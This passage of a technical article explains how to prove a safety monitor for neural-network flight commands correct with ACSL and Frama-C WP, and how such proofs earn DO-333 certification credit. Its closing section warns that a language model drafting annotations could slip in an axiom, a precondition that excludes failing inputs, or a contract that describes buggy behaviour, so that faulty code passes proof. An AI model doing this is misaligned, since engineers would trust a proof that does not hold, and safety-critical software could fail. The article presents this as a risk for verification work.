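      assumes !\is_finite(cmd);
      ensures \result == 0 && *out == 0;
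    complete behaviors;
    disjoint behaviors;
*/
int limit_pitch(float cmd, float *out)
{
    if (!isfinite(cmd)) { *out = 0.0f; return 0; }
    if (cmd > LIM)        *out = LIM;
    else if (cmd < -LIM)  *out = -LIM;
    else                  *out = cmd;
    return 1;
}
```

Each `behavior` is one case of the requirement. Its `assumes` clause gives the condition on entry, and its `ensures` clause gives the result. A function that always wrote 0 would no longer pass, because the case `inside` requires the network's command. The `complete` clause requires a proof that every input falls under some case. If the engineer had forgotten `invalid`, no case would cover a NaN, and under the Float model this proof would fail before anyone looked at the code. The `disjoint` clause requires a proof that no input falls under two cases, which catches contradictions between overlapping cases.

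The contract has a separate `\is_finite(*out)` clause because `==` between two floats in an ACSL contract compares the real numbers they denote, and a NaN denotes none (Marché, 2013, *full IEEE754 model in Jessie*). ACSL has the predicate `\eq_float` for the IEEE comparison.

The weakest precondition now holds for every value of `cmd`. Non-finite values take the first branch, so `cmd` is finite when it reaches the two comparisons. If both comparisons fail, `cmd` must be between −15 and 15.

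### Loops

The three rules cannot handle a loop whose number of passes is unknown, since the formula would need a separate piece for each possible number. The engineer has to supply a loop invariant I, a statement that is true before the loop and after every pass. If b is the loop's condition, there are three things to prove:

- P ⇒ I, where P is what holds on reaching the loop
- {I ∧ b} body {I}
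- I ∧ ¬b ⇒ Q

This is ordinary mathematical induction. Suppose an input check has to reject a set of n sensor readings if any of them is not finite:

```c
/*@ requires n >= 0 && \valid_read(x + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns \nothing;
    ensures \result != 0 <==>
      (\forall integer k; 0 <= k < n ==> \is_finite(x[k]));
*/
int all_finite(const float *x, int n)
{
    int i = 0;
    /*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= n;
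        loop invariant
          \forall integer k; 0 <= k < i ==> \is_finite(x[k]);
        loop assigns i;
        loop variant n - i;
    */
    while (i < n) {
        if (!isfinite(x[i])) return 0;
        i++;
    }
    return 1;
}
```

Before the loop, i is 0 and the second invariant covers no readings. Each pass checks one more reading, which the invariant then covers. When the loop ends, i is at least n. The first invariant keeps i at most n, so i equals n and the second invariant covers the whole array. The variant n − i falls by 1 with each pass and is never negative inside the loop, so the loop must end.

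Without the second invariant, the code would still be correct but the proof would fail, because the invariants are WP's only information about earlier passes through the loop. Finding invariants is one of the few parts of the proof work that remain manual. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, describes a process at Airbus that generates ACSL contracts from formal designs, but engineers there still write the loop invariants by hand, along with hints for conditions that the solvers cannot prove alone.

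### What the proof takes for granted

A finished proof rests on several assumptions, some of which WP prints and others of which the engineer simply has to know.

Pointers must be valid and, where the proof needs it, separate. The contract of `limit_pitch` requires validity, but separation can be easy to overlook. Suppose a later version also limits how fast the pitch may change, and reads the previous command from a global variable `last_cmd`. If a caller passes `&last_cmd` as `out`, the function overwrites the value it is comparing against. WP's default memory model assumes that a variable like `last_cmd` is separate from anything the function writes through a pointer, unless the function itself takes the variable's address. Baudin and colleagues note that WP lists such assumptions as extra contract clauses, but that the option for checking them is still experimental.

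When WP proves a caller, it doesn't look inside the called functions. It proves that their preconditions hold and then assumes their postconditions, so each called function must satisfy its own contract. The limiter's proof therefore depends on the aircraft's library satisfying the contract assumed for `isfinite`. (Some compiler settings would delete the `isfinite` test, a problem that belongs to the step from source code to executable.) If a function has neither a body nor an `assigns` clause, Frama-C infers from its declaration what memory it might change, and warns that this inference is unsafe.

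Frama-C's *user manual 33.0 Arsenic* describes how the platform tracks these dependencies. When WP proves a postcondition from an unproved property, the postcondition has the status "valid under hypothesis". The postcondition of an external function is "considered valid" until someone establishes it by other means. The manual also cautions that, as long as any property in the program remains unproved, there is no certainty about the rest.

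Contracts for the called functions also protect against misunderstandings between programmers. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues) notes that proving each function separately, with stubs in place of the functions it calls, misses errors in which the caller misinterprets what a called function does. A programmer could easily misread a return value of 0 from `limit_pitch` as "no fault". A proof of the caller would expose this error, but only if it uses the limiter's actual contract and the caller's own contract states when the recovery function must engage.

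WP analyses the function as if it ran alone, so its proof holds only if no other task or interrupt writes to the same memory while the function runs. If the limiter read the network's output through a pointer instead of receiving a copy, the network's task could replace a harmless 10 with a NaN between the last comparison and the assignment to `*out`. Passing `cmd` by value prevents this inside the limiter, but the caller must still read it safely. If a shared variable is marked `volatile`, WP by default assumes nothing about the value that each read returns. Frama-C also has an analysis for finding shared variables, Mthread, which according to its *Latest News* page has been part of the open-source release since version 31 and now covers interrupt handlers.

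The preconditions must not contradict each other. A prover can derive any postcondition, even a false one, from `requires cmd > LIM && cmd < -LIM`, because no input satisfies that precondition. WP offers "smoke tests" that check for contradictions by trying to prove "false" from the preconditions. If "false" is proved, the contract is faulty, but the prover may miss a contradiction.

Finally, the tool itself must be sound, and Frama-C has had soundness errors. Ian (2016) reported that the version of WP at the time could prove "false", from which anything follows, after a call to a function whose contract specified a NaN result. The current Float model dates from a later release, version 21. Two versions after that, the developers withdrew support for contracts on individual statements because of soundness bugs, and the notes for version 30 include a fix for a missing overflow alarm. Applicants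 therefore need evidence about the exact version and options they use.

### Memory from one cycle to the next

A monitor rarely acts on a single bad reading. It might tolerate two invalid commands and switch to the recovery function on the third in a row, which takes a persistence counter. It then usually stays switched until someone resets it, which takes a latch. An ACSL contract describes one call of one function, so it can only state how these values change in a single cycle:

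```c
struct trip { int bad; int latched; };

/*@ requires \valid(s) && 0 <= s->bad <= 3;
    assigns s->bad, s->latched;
    ensures ok != 0 ==> s->bad == 0;
    ensures ok == 0 ==> s->bad == \min(\old(s->bad) + 1, 3);
    ensures s->latched != 0 <==>
            (\old(s->latched) != 0 || s->bad == 3);
*/
void update_trip(int ok, struct trip *s);
```

Here `ok` is the value that `limit_pitch` returned, and `\old` refers to a value at the start of the call. The counter stops at 3, so it cannot overflow however long the fault lasts, and it always ends within the range that the next call requires.

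The main requirement, that the recovery function stays in control after three invalid commands in a row, concerns a sequence of calls. To prove it, one shows by induction that `bad` always equals the number of invalid commands since the last valid one, up to a maximum of 3. This is true at power-up if both fields start at zero, and the contract preserves it from each cycle to the next. If the program had a main loop in C, this statement could be its loop invariant. On many flight computers, however, the operating system calls the function at fixed intervals, and the C code contains no such loop. ACSL has global invariants, which hold throughout a program, but WP does not support them yet.

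The induction also fails if any other function resets `latched`. The engineer can rule this out by proving `assigns` clauses for the rest of the program, but this may take many annotations. With the MetAcsl plug-in, the engineer can instead state once, for the whole program, that only `update_trip` may write to `latched`.

Dordowsky (2015), in *An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C*, met these difficulties in real code. His company, ESG, had developed a military helicopter sensor with Level D software. Every 500 milliseconds, one function compared two temperature sensors. Much like `update_trip`, it tolerated two consecutive disagreements before reporting an error. But its counter was a static variable inside the function, so it wasn't visible in the header file, where the contract belonged.

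Dordowsky added a ghost variable, which exists only in annotations, to mirror such hidden state. In a simpler function treated the same way, the proof relied on the assumption that the ghost variable equalled the real one at the start of each call. The prover could not prove this, so someone would have had to justify it separately. He also had to omit the `assigns` clause there, because it could not name the hidden variable. In `update_trip`, the state is a parameter, which avoids both problems but exposes the function's internals to its callers.

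The temperature function also obtained its readings by calling other functions, so the readings did not exist on entry and could not appear in `assumes` clauses. Without those clauses, Dordowsky lost the built-in checks for completeness and disjointness and had to write them out as long postconditions. He recommends a design rule that functions should receive their inputs as parameters. The exercise ended before he could complete or explain every proof, but he found two places where the code was correct and the English requirements were misleading. One of them concerned how many consecutive disagreements the function tolerates.

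For properties over time, Dordowsky suggests Aoraï, a Frama-C plug-in that translates a diagram of states and transitions into ACSL annotations for WP to prove. For the persistence counter, the states would be zero, one and two invalid commands, plus "tripped", which would have no transition to any other state. When he wrote, Aoraï also accepted linear temporal logic, a notation for statements with "always" and "eventually". Frama-C's developers have since removed that option, describing it as "almost unused".

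Even an automaton of this kind counts calls rather than milliseconds. If the recovery function must take over within 60 milliseconds and the function should run every 20 milliseconds, three calls are enough only if the scheduler never skips one. If it skips one, the recovery function takes over late even though every contract still holds.

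## How DO-333 turns a proof into certification credit

When WP has proved every goal for `limit_pitch`, the applicant has evidence, but the authority has not yet accepted it in place of any test or review. Under the previous edition, DO-178B, applicants had to argue for such credit project by project, because the document mentioned formal methods only as a possible alternative. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) reports that Airbus obtained credit this way for the A380, though persuading the authorities was apparently not easy.

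DO-333 replaces that negotiation with published conditions and objectives. An applicant can use it for one function or for most of the software. Brown and colleagues note that the ordinary DO-178 guidance still applies where a requirement stays in plain English.

### Conditions on the method

The notation must be formal in DO-333's sense, with an exactly defined meaning. ACSL was designed to come close to this. C meets this requirement less well because it leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments. A coding standard has to ban code whose result depends on such choices.

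The applicant must also justify the soundness of the method. Cofer (2015) writes in *Are You Qualified For This Position?* that the typical evidence is peer-reviewed papers, and that the condition applies to the underlying method, not to the program that implements it. For WP, the papers would start with Hoare's and Dijkstra's work on weakest preconditions. Joyce, who served on the group that drafted DO-333, was less comfortable with this condition and saw no settled answer on what objective evidence of soundness an authority should receive. The organisers of a 2015 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, added that most practising engineers do not understand soundness well.

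The applicant must also describe and justify each assumption. For the protective layer, these include most of the conditions a WP proof depends on: that pointers are valid and separate, that no interrupt writes to the same memory, and that the library's `isfinite` satisfies its contract. Each one needs its own evidence, such as a review of the scheduler's configuration.

Finally, someone has to check that the formula matches the English requirement. DO-333 calls this requirement formalization correctness. The formula must be a "conservative representation" of the requirement, so that whatever is true of the formula is also true of the original. Joyce gives the example of a controller that turns a power supply on and off in response to three inputs, x, y and z. An engineer simplifies the model by leaving out y. The simplified model implies that after z turns the power off, it stays off until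 the next x, but in the real controller y can also turn the power on. A conservative model would allow the power to come on at any moment. WP's Real model fails in the same way, because it leaves out NaNs and so lets WP prove that the limiter never returns one.

### Qualifying the proof tool

A proof tool also needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a certification activity and nobody verifies its output. This is the usual situation with WP, since nobody rechecks the solvers' answers by hand. The rules are in a separate document, DO-330, which defines five tool qualification levels from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. DO-178C selects the level from the way the applicant uses the tool and the assurance level of the airborne software:

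| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: its output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: it could miss an error, and its result also justifies dropping other verification or development work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: it could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

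If engineers use WP only in place of reading the source code against its low-level requirements, they claim credit only for what WP examined, which is criterion 3 and TQL-5. If they also drop the unit tests of the executable, they claim credit for something WP never examines. The slides *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* use proof of code against low-level requirements as their example of criterion 2. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that the level is stricter for this criterion because DO-178C relies on several successive filters to catch errors, and this use of a tool removes one. An applicant who wants to replace unit tests of a Level A or B monitor should therefore expect to need TQL-4.

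TQL-4 differs from TQL-5 mainly in requiring more information about the inside of the tool. For TQL-5, the tool's user writes down what the tool must do for the project and tests that it does so in the environment where engineers will run it. One test for WP could be to run it on the first version of the limiter, which it must fail to prove under the Float model. TQL-4 adds more detail about the tool's architecture, requirements for everything the tool does, including functions the project never uses, and verification that it meets those requirements. This could be a lot of work for an open-source platform with many plug-ins and external solvers.

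Cofer describes qualification at TQL-1 to TQL-4 as still difficult, with essentially the same objectives as for the airborne software itself. Pothon insists that TQL-4 is not meant to keep such tools out, and gives two options if the tool's data fall short. The applicant can accept TQL-5 and limit the credit to the data the tool checked, which here would mean keeping the unit tests. For an off-the-shelf tool, DO-330 also allows the applicant to supply the missing data. When an applicant updates DO-178B software to DO-178C, the FAA accepts a verification tool's existing qualification if TQL-5 is enough, but calls for requalification if the tool needs TQL-4.

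At TQL-5, then, an authority accepts a theorem prover largely because it passes a finite set of tests. Cofer defends this, arguing that a higher bar would discourage people from using tools that find real defects. This is reasonable, because the prover only has to be as dependable as the reviews and tests it replaces, and those miss errors too. But the bug that once let WP prove "false" appeared only after a call to a function with an unusual contract, and a project's qualification tests could easily have missed it.

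A proof that a second program can check would be better evidence. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, investigated this for NASA because formal tools had rarely been qualified. They simulated qualifying the model checker Kind 2 and looked at having such a tool output a certificate containing its proof. A separate, much simpler program verifies the certificate, so the applicant can qualify that program instead of the model checker. For WP, such a program would have to check how the verification conditions were calculated as well as the solvers' answers, because an error in either could make faulty code appear correct.

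### The source code and the executable

DO-333 has its own versions of DO-178C's tables of objectives, marked with the prefix FM. Table FM.A-5 covers source code. In *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, Moy (2017) argues that proof can address six of its objectives: that the code complies with the low-level requirements and the architecture, is verifiable, conforms to standards, traces to the requirements, and is accurate and consistent. Moy manages SPARK, a restricted form of Ada with its own proof tools, and some of these results follow from SPARK's restrictions on Ada. With C, a WP proof directly supports compliance with the low-level requirements, and the run-time error guards help with accuracy and consistency. Conformance to standards still needs a separate coding standard and a way to enforce it.

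The same table adds objectives for the analysis itself. Reviewers must confirm that the proof procedures and results are correct and that every discrepancy is explained. For `limit_pitch`, they would check that the engineer ran WP with the Float model and the run-time guards, and ask for an explanation of any goal that timed out.

Credit under table FM.A-5 mostly reduces manual review, because developers verify source code under DO-178C by review and analysis. Credit under table FM.A-6, which covers the executable object code, reduces testing. A unit proof addresses two of the objectives in FM.A-6, compliance with the low-level requirements and robustness against them. Developers normally meet both with unit tests of each function.

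Using formal methods adds objectives to the tables for requirements and source code, but not to FM.A-6, the table for the executable. *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), a paper from the standard's user group, the Forum for Aeronautical Software, explains that the effect on the executable appears instead in the next table, FM.A-7. The objectives added there include property preservation, which is usually shown by analyzing how the compiler translates the source code. Without it, a proof about C source code does not count toward the objectives in FM.A-6.

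Robustness against low-level requirements needs care because a proof covers only the inputs that the precondition allows. AdaCore distinguishes abnormal inputs with an external cause, such as a failed sensor, from those caused by a defect elsewhere in the software. The limiter's contract handles external faults with an ordinary requirement, the case `invalid`, which states what happens to a NaN or an infinity. It handles internal defects with the precondition `\valid(out)`, and each caller's proof must show that the caller never passes a bad pointer. If a caller has no such proof, the applicant must find other evidence that the function never receives a bad pointer from it, because nothing has verified how the function behaves with one.

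### The tests that remain

A unit proof does not replace tests against high-level requirements on the target computer. Brown and colleagues, writing about the draft of DO-333, state that testing will always be mandatory and will be the primary means of verifying the executable. Moy and Ledinot report that Airbus, for example, states its high-level requirements informally and tests the integrated software, including its timing and its interaction with the hardware.

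One of these tests for the protective layer would feed in three consecutive invalid commands and check whether the recovery function takes over within 60 milliseconds. It could reveal a scheduler that skips a cycle, or an input routine that delivers altitude where the monitor expects airspeed. The contracts of `limit_pitch` and `update_trip` would hold in both cases. But the test samples only a few sequences of events.

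An applicant also has to decide where proof ends and unit testing begins. Joyce quotes the drafting group's conclusion that it was only practical to establish coverage of a software component with either formal methods or tests, not a combination of the two. AdaCore's "hybrid verification" fits this rule because engineers prove some components and test others. If a proof relies on a called function's contract and engineers cannot prove that contract, they can support it with tests. For the protective layer, they might prove the limiter and the persistence counter, and test the driver that reads the sensors.

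### Replacing structural coverage

When structural coverage analysis finds a line that no test reaches, the cause may be a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that serves no requirement. A proof does not execute the code, so this analysis does not apply to it. DO-333 instead defines four activities in table FM.A-7 to look for the same problems.

The first is to show that the analysis covers each requirement completely. A finished proof doesn't leave the gap that a missing test would, but an unjustified assumption could still leave cases uncovered. If the proof assumes that airspeed is between 0 and 400 knots, the applicant must show that the input check enforces that range.

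The applicant must then show that the set of requirements is complete. Every input condition must have a specified output, and every output must have specified conditions. ACSL's `complete behaviors` clause covers the first half for a single function. For the second half, a tool can check that each case mentions each output, and a reviewer judges whether the stated values are adequate. All four cases of the `limit_pitch` contract specify both the return value and `*out`, so the contract would pass the tool's check. Brown and colleagues state that structural coverage analysis becomes necessary again if the applicant cannot demonstrate completeness.

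Completeness in this sense covers only the inputs and outputs that somebody has already identified. Suppose the network commands −15 degrees in one cycle and +15 in the next. Both commands are within the limits, so the limiter passes them on, and the aircraft pitches violently. The contract specifies an output for every value of `cmd`, but nobody thought to limit the rate of change, and the function doesn't receive the previous command. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot detect all missing requirements. Structural coverage would not reveal this omission either, since there is no rate-limit code for the tests to miss. Someone would have to find it through a review, a simulation or the system safety process.

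The third activity is to look for unintended data flow, where an output depends on an input that the design does not connect to it. The limiter's original contract required only a result between −15 and +15, so a function could meet it while choosing its result according to a maintenance flag left over from development. The stronger contract rules this out because it fixes the exact output for every command. Where a contract allows more than one output for the same input, engineers compare the data flow in the code with the design. Moy and Ledinot mention a Frama-C notation, Fan-C, for doing this with a tool.

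The last activity is to detect extraneous code, meaning code that traces to no requirement. Most of the work is already done by this point, provided that the contracts fix every output. Any code that can run was part of the proof, so it can have no effect on the results beyond what the requirements state. Unreachable code is different. A programmer might leave this line in the limiter:

```c
if (cmd > LIM && cmd < -LIM) *out = 90.0f;
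```

No command is both above 15 and below −15, so the assignment never runs, and WP proves the contract as before. DO-178C still requires the line to be identified, and DO-333 specifies "review or analysis (other than formal)" for this because no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a given line is reachable. A tool that caught every dead line would have to flag every line it could not show to be reachable, which on real software would be too many to be useful. Reducing the false alarms to a tolerable number would make the tool miss some dead code and so be unsound, which the guidance does not allow. Reading a few hundred lines of monitor code is a fairly small task.

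In 2011, Joyce was not convinced that this replacement would work in practice. People did not commonly use formal methods to find unintended functions, and he warned that without a practical substitute for structural coverage, applicants might do almost as much testing as before. This problem largely goes away if someone writes contracts that determine every output.

### The flash memory example

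An appendix to DO-333 works through a unit proof of a small C function with Caveat, the tool Airbus used before Frama-C. AdaCore has reproduced the example in SPARK. The high-level requirement is to check that every location in a zone of flash memory holds 0xFF, and to report a failure if any does not.

The low-level requirement consists of a text description and formal properties. One property is that the procedure reads only the memory zone. The postcondition requires that if every location equals 0xFF, the procedure returns OK and the failure record contains the code for "no error". Otherwise, it must return NOT_OK and the record must contain the code for a flash failure. The procedure loops through the zone and stops at the first wrong value. Its loop invariants are that all locations so far were correct and that no failure has been recorded. SPARK's prover then reports nine successful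 checks, including the postcondition, the data dependencies and the array index.

AdaCore lists the objectives to which the example contributes:

| DO-333 table | Objectives |
|---|---|
| FM.A-4, low-level requirements | Accurate and consistent; conform to standards; correctly formalised; method justified |
| FM.A-5, source code | Complies with low-level requirements; proof procedures correct; results correct and discrepancies explained; method justified |
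| FM.A-6, executable object code | Complies with low-level requirements; robust against them |
| FM.A-7, verification of verification | Low-level requirements covered; the four alternatives to structural coverage; property preservation; method justified |

Some of these objectives need work beyond the proof, and AdaCore repeats DO-333's warning that "functional tests are always required to establish correctness of the overall system". The list omits the objective that low-level requirements comply with high-level ones.

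AdaCore's version shows why that matters. It stores the zone as 32-bit words and compares each word with 0xFF, which is 0x000000FF in 32 bits. Erased flash memory normally reads as all ones, so an erased word would be 0xFFFFFFFF, and the procedure would report a failure even though the memory was fine. Whether this is an error depends on whether "location" in the high-level requirement means a byte or a word. Proof cannot detect such an error, because the code and the postcondition contain the same comparison. A reviewer might notice it, and a test on the real memory would reveal it immediately.

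The postcondition also has a gap relevant to the completeness check, because it specifies only one of the failure record's five fields. The other four hold details such as the value found and the value expected, and the proof would still succeed if the procedure filled them with arbitrary values. Unless the text description covers these fields, the applicant would have to extend the requirements or go back to structural coverage for this procedure.

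AdaCore has commented out the declaration that would mark the memory as volatile, so the proof treats the zone as an ordinary array and assumes that only the program can change it. That is reasonable if nothing else writes to the flash memory during the check, but the applicant would also have to show that nothing else does.

### Recognition by the FAA and EASA

The FAA's circular and its EASA counterpart both recognise DO-333. An applicant must set out the approach at the start, in a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification. The plan should explain how the project will apply DO-178C and the supplement together, which of their objectives apply to each software component, and how the planned activities will satisfy them. For the protective layer, it would identify which functions the engineers will prove and which they will test.

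Companies with an established DO-178B process for formal methods can keep using it for new software if, among other conditions, the authority accepted it on an earlier certified project. If they do, they cannot declare that the software satisfies DO-178C.

In February 2017, five years after DO-333 was adopted, Moy wrote that no certification project had yet acknowledged using it. He blamed the lack of a general consensus on how to apply it. By then AdaCore had discussed a detailed process for SPARK with both authorities. Moy said the authorities looked favourably on applicants who use such methods, though he managed a product that depends on DO-333.

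EASA also notes in its guidance that formal methods may improve the detection of run-time errors. For Levels A and B, however, it recommends considering protection mechanisms that operate in flight, because relying on static analysis alone may not be appropriate. An applicant who had proved that the network never outputs a NaN would therefore still have good reason to keep the `isfinite` test in the limiter.

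### Credit for code connected to a neural network

DO-333's objectives concern the relations between requirements, source code and executable, so they do not depend on where a function's inputs come from. The contract, proof and objectives for `limit_pitch` would be the same whether its command came from a pilot's sidestick, a conventional autopilot or a neural network. Joyce points out that DO-178 is not a safety standard and takes the safety requirements as given. A proof of monitor code should therefore earn the same credit as a proof of any other C code at the same assurance level, though this is an inference from the objectives, not a ruling by either authority.

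The network can still add work. The safety process may assign the monitor a higher level because of what the network could do, which adds objectives and can raise the tool qualification level from TQL-5 to TQL-4. The proof can also depend on an assumption about the network. If the engineers had chosen the precondition `requires !\is_NaN(cmd)` for the limiter, the applicant would have to justify it with evidence about the network before claiming any credit.

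## What aircraft makers have proved and what it cost

Airbus was using proofs in place of tests years before DO-333 set terms for doing so. In 2001, Airbus began passing formal tools from its researchers to the teams that write its avionics software. From 2002, those teams used the prover Caveat on some of their most critical C code. Caveat came from CEA, the French atomic energy commission, which also develops Frama-C's WP plug-in.

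### Unit proof with Caveat

Caveat works much like WP. As Souyris and colleagues describe it, an engineer wrote each function's low-level requirements in Caveat's own logical language during detailed design. The tool then tried to prove that the finished C code met them, one function at a time. When it could not finish a proof, the engineer could transform the remaining formula step by step in an interactive editor, until the formula reduced to "true" or the reason it could not became clear. Caveat accepted only part of C. Correnson (2017), in *From 80% to 99%*, lists limits on aliasing, where two pointers refer to the same memory.

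Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof replaced some of the testing of critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. It replaced tests of each function on inputs inside and outside the normal range, except tests for run-time errors. Airbus had to negotiate this credit as an alternative method of compliance with DO-178B. Wiels, Delmas and colleagues (2012), in *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software*, confirm that the negotiation succeeded for the A380.

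Moy, Ledinot and their co-authors, one of whom is an Airbus engineer, say that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, even counting the extra analysis of the compiler's output. They don't quantify the saving, which they attribute mainly to maintenance. When a programmer changes a function, the team can rerun the proof, but with testing somebody may have to work out new inputs and expected results by hand.

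### Contracts from a design language

Caveat did less to reduce costs across the company. In 2018, Brahmi and colleagues at Airbus put verification at about 70% of the cost of developing avionics software, and the share was still growing. Proof and static analysis had improved efficiency only to a limited extent. Most designs were still written in informal pseudo-code, so engineers spent a lot of effort preparing inputs for the tools.

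Airbus therefore made the design itself formal. Engineers write each low-level requirement in an in-house language called DCSL (Design Contract Specification Language), and a compiler translates it into an ACSL contract for WP. The compiler can instead turn the requirement into a unit test, for which the engineer supplies only the input values. If a function is hard to prove, the team can test it without rewriting the requirement. A configuration file records whether each function is proved or tested.

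Brahmi and colleagues demonstrate this on a driver for direct memory access, in which hardware copies data without involving the processor. One function reads a status register and reports whether a transfer is in progress, has failed or has finished. Its contract has a case for each, much like the contract of `limit_pitch`. The contract also requires the function to read the register exactly once. If it read the register twice, the hardware could change the contents in between, and the function could combine an old "busy" bit with a new "error" bit. The compiler expresses this requirement in ACSL by generating a list of every read and write, which must contain a single entry when the function returns. WP proved the function automatically. Across the whole driver library, the tools generated 78% of the design, code and verification data, and people wrote the rest.

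A protective layer could use the same kind of requirement. If it reads the network's output from shared memory, a contract that allows exactly one read would rule out checking one value and passing on another.

WP's assumptions need separate evidence, and Airbus gets much of it from other tools. Astrée, an analyser based on abstract interpretation, checks that pointers are valid and separate and that arithmetic does not overflow. Another analyser, Fluctuat, bounds the rounding errors in floating-point code. If the errors are small enough, engineers prove the code as if it worked with real numbers, because the provers are weak at floating-point arithmetic. Doing this for the limiter would be dangerous, because the limiter must handle a NaN from the network, and a bound on rounding errors does not show that the network will never send one.

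The move from Caveat to WP took a long time. CEA completed WP and a set of migration aids in 2012 and extended WP's interactive features in 2016, according to slides from the Collège de France (2021). In 2018, Brahmi and colleagues still described the replacement as under way.

### How much Airbus proved

Airbus wanted the new process to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. In 2018, with two medium-sized projects under way, it had not reached that target. Brahmi and colleagues had no firm measurements yet, but were very confident of a 50% productivity gain in those two phases. If that means 50% more output for the same money, those phases would cost a third less for the same software. The percentage saving on a whole project would be smaller, because the figure leaves out activities such as integration testing.

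They estimated that unit proof could verify about 90% of the implementation and that about 90% of the proofs were automatic once an engineer had supplied the loop invariants.

A later paper, *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019), covers much more code. It gives figures for three new products after two years of use. About 60 developers had written 3,315 C functions and 230 assembly routines. They proved 98.5% of the C functions and tested the rest. Unit proof does not apply to assembly, so it covered about 92% of all units, close to the earlier estimate. The developers wrote loop invariants for 336 functions (10%) and had to finish some proofs interactively for 75 (2.3%).

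The certification authority accepted the projects' plans, and the teams kept to their schedules. Airbus now requires the process for all new avionics software it develops in-house. This is the strongest evidence so far that unit proof works on ordinary avionics code written by ordinary developers. However, the first products were still unfinished, and accepting a plan does not mean accepting the evidence later produced under it. The figures also measure how much Airbus proved but not how much money it saved.

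Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues also list some bad habits. Developers sometimes split the software into too many small functions, and sometimes wrote the code before the contract. The second habit seems more worrying, because someone who writes a contract from finished code may simply describe what the code does, including its mistakes, and the proof will still succeed.

### Dassault's robustness proofs

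Dassault Aviation has experimented with formal verification since 2004, on the digital flight controls of its Falcon business jets. Its engineers draw the control laws as diagrams, and a generator turns these into C. According to Moy and Ledinot, the units Dassault analysed averaged about 50,000 lines, whereas Airbus proves one function at a time. Dassault's properties are correspondingly simpler. It wanted to show that abnormal inputs could not violate any of a few hundred assertions in the model, about 90% of which specified ranges of values. A typical assertion might be that a square-root routine never receives a negative number.

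One Frama-C plug-in, which uses abstract interpretation and accounts for floating-point rounding, proved about 85% of the assertions and also checked for overflow. A second plug-in, WP, proved the rest with the help of several automatic provers. The analysis could not reach a conclusion until someone added a few assertions about the results of library functions that do heavy numerical work. Finding these assertions required deep knowledge of both the model and abstract interpretation.

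Dassault had previously justified these assertions by hand because it judged that tests would be costly and inconclusive. The manual work took about a person-month per release. Setting up the automated analysis takes about the same effort, so the first release saves nothing. For later releases, the people who verify the model can rerun the analysis themselves, which saves roughly a person-month each time. Five releases would save about four person-months, unless a major change to the algorithms forced the experts to revisit their assertions. These figures compare proof with manual analysis, so they do not show whether proof takes less work than testing.

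### A smaller company's attempt

ESG, the German company behind the helicopter sensor, had neither Airbus's design tools nor its team of specialists. Dordowsky wanted to find out whether a medium-sized firm could use ACSL and WP on real low-level requirements. He chose four functions that together check the sensor's temperature:

| Function | Task | Conditions | Proved | Not proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
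| `cbit_set_work_cond` | Records an abnormal working condition | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| `cbit_check_temperature` | Compares two sensors and counts disagreements | 22 | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| `acq_measure_temp` | Converts voltages into temperatures | 237 | 221 | 1 | 15 |
| `adc_read` | Reads the voltages from the hardware | – | – | – | – |

WP left at least one verification condition unproved in each of the four functions, although its overall rate of 92% (243 of 265) sounds close to Airbus's results. For a unit proof to earn credit, somebody would have had to justify each unproved condition, and Dordowsky ran out of time before he could explain the 15 timeouts.

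All of these came from the temperature conversion. The relation between voltage and temperature involves an exponential, which Dordowsky wrote into the contract, but his version of WP did not support it. He replaced the exponential with a series of straight lines, and the prover timed out. The C code searches a table of 100 values instead of calculating an exponential, so the difficulty lay in stating what the table should contain.

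WP could not process `adc_read` because the function uses compiler-specific C extensions to access hardware registers. Dordowsky recommends confining such code to very small routines and reviewing them by hand. A protective layer would need the same kind of hand-reviewed routines wherever it reads a sensor directly.

One failed proof revealed a conflict between two requirements. The first requires the working condition to be set to "temperature low" when the temperature is below the limit. But the function that stores the working condition keeps the old value if that value is already another abnormal condition. Dordowsky had to add this exception to the caller's contract before WP could prove it. A monitor could easily have a similar conflict, for example over which fault it reports when a sensor fails just as the network sends an invalid command, and tests that inject one fault at a time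 would miss it.

The annotations were about as long as the source code, or longer, and Dordowsky found that reading them took training. He recommended ACSL and Frama-C only for the parts of highly safety-critical software that need extra scrutiny, with an experienced consultant on hand. He used a 2013 release of the tools and advised repeating the study after a year or two. Airbus's later figures suggest that much of the difficulty came from the tools and from code not designed for proof.

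In 2012, NASA commissioned case studies of a flight guidance system to help newcomers, because it expected companies to need more help than DO-333 offers. Darren Cofer and Steven Miller of Rockwell Collins wrote one for each class of formal method, focusing on the evidence each produces for DO-178C's verification objectives. An applicant can use the results as a model for its own documents, but they aren't a complete certification effort, so they don't set a precedent for what an authority will accept.

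### Contracts and invariants written by a language model

Much of the remaining manual work is writing annotations, which language models can draft. How much checking a draft needs depends on whether it is a loop invariant or a contract.

A wrong loop invariant does little harm, because WP has to prove the invariant too. If the proof fails, the engineer asks the model for another. Once WP has proved an invariant, it doesn't matter whether a specialist or a model wrote it. The engineer does have to check that the model added nothing else. The model could insert an axiom, which WP accepts without proof, or a precondition that excludes the input that breaks the code, such as `requires !\is_NaN(cmd)` for the first limiter.

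No tool can check a contract in this way, because the contract is what WP checks the code against. If an engineer gives a language model the first limiter and asks for a complete contract, it could correctly infer that the function returns NaN when given NaN, and add a case requiring this. WP, using the Float model, could then prove the faulty function correct against that contract. Airbus's developers run the same risk when they write the code before the contract.

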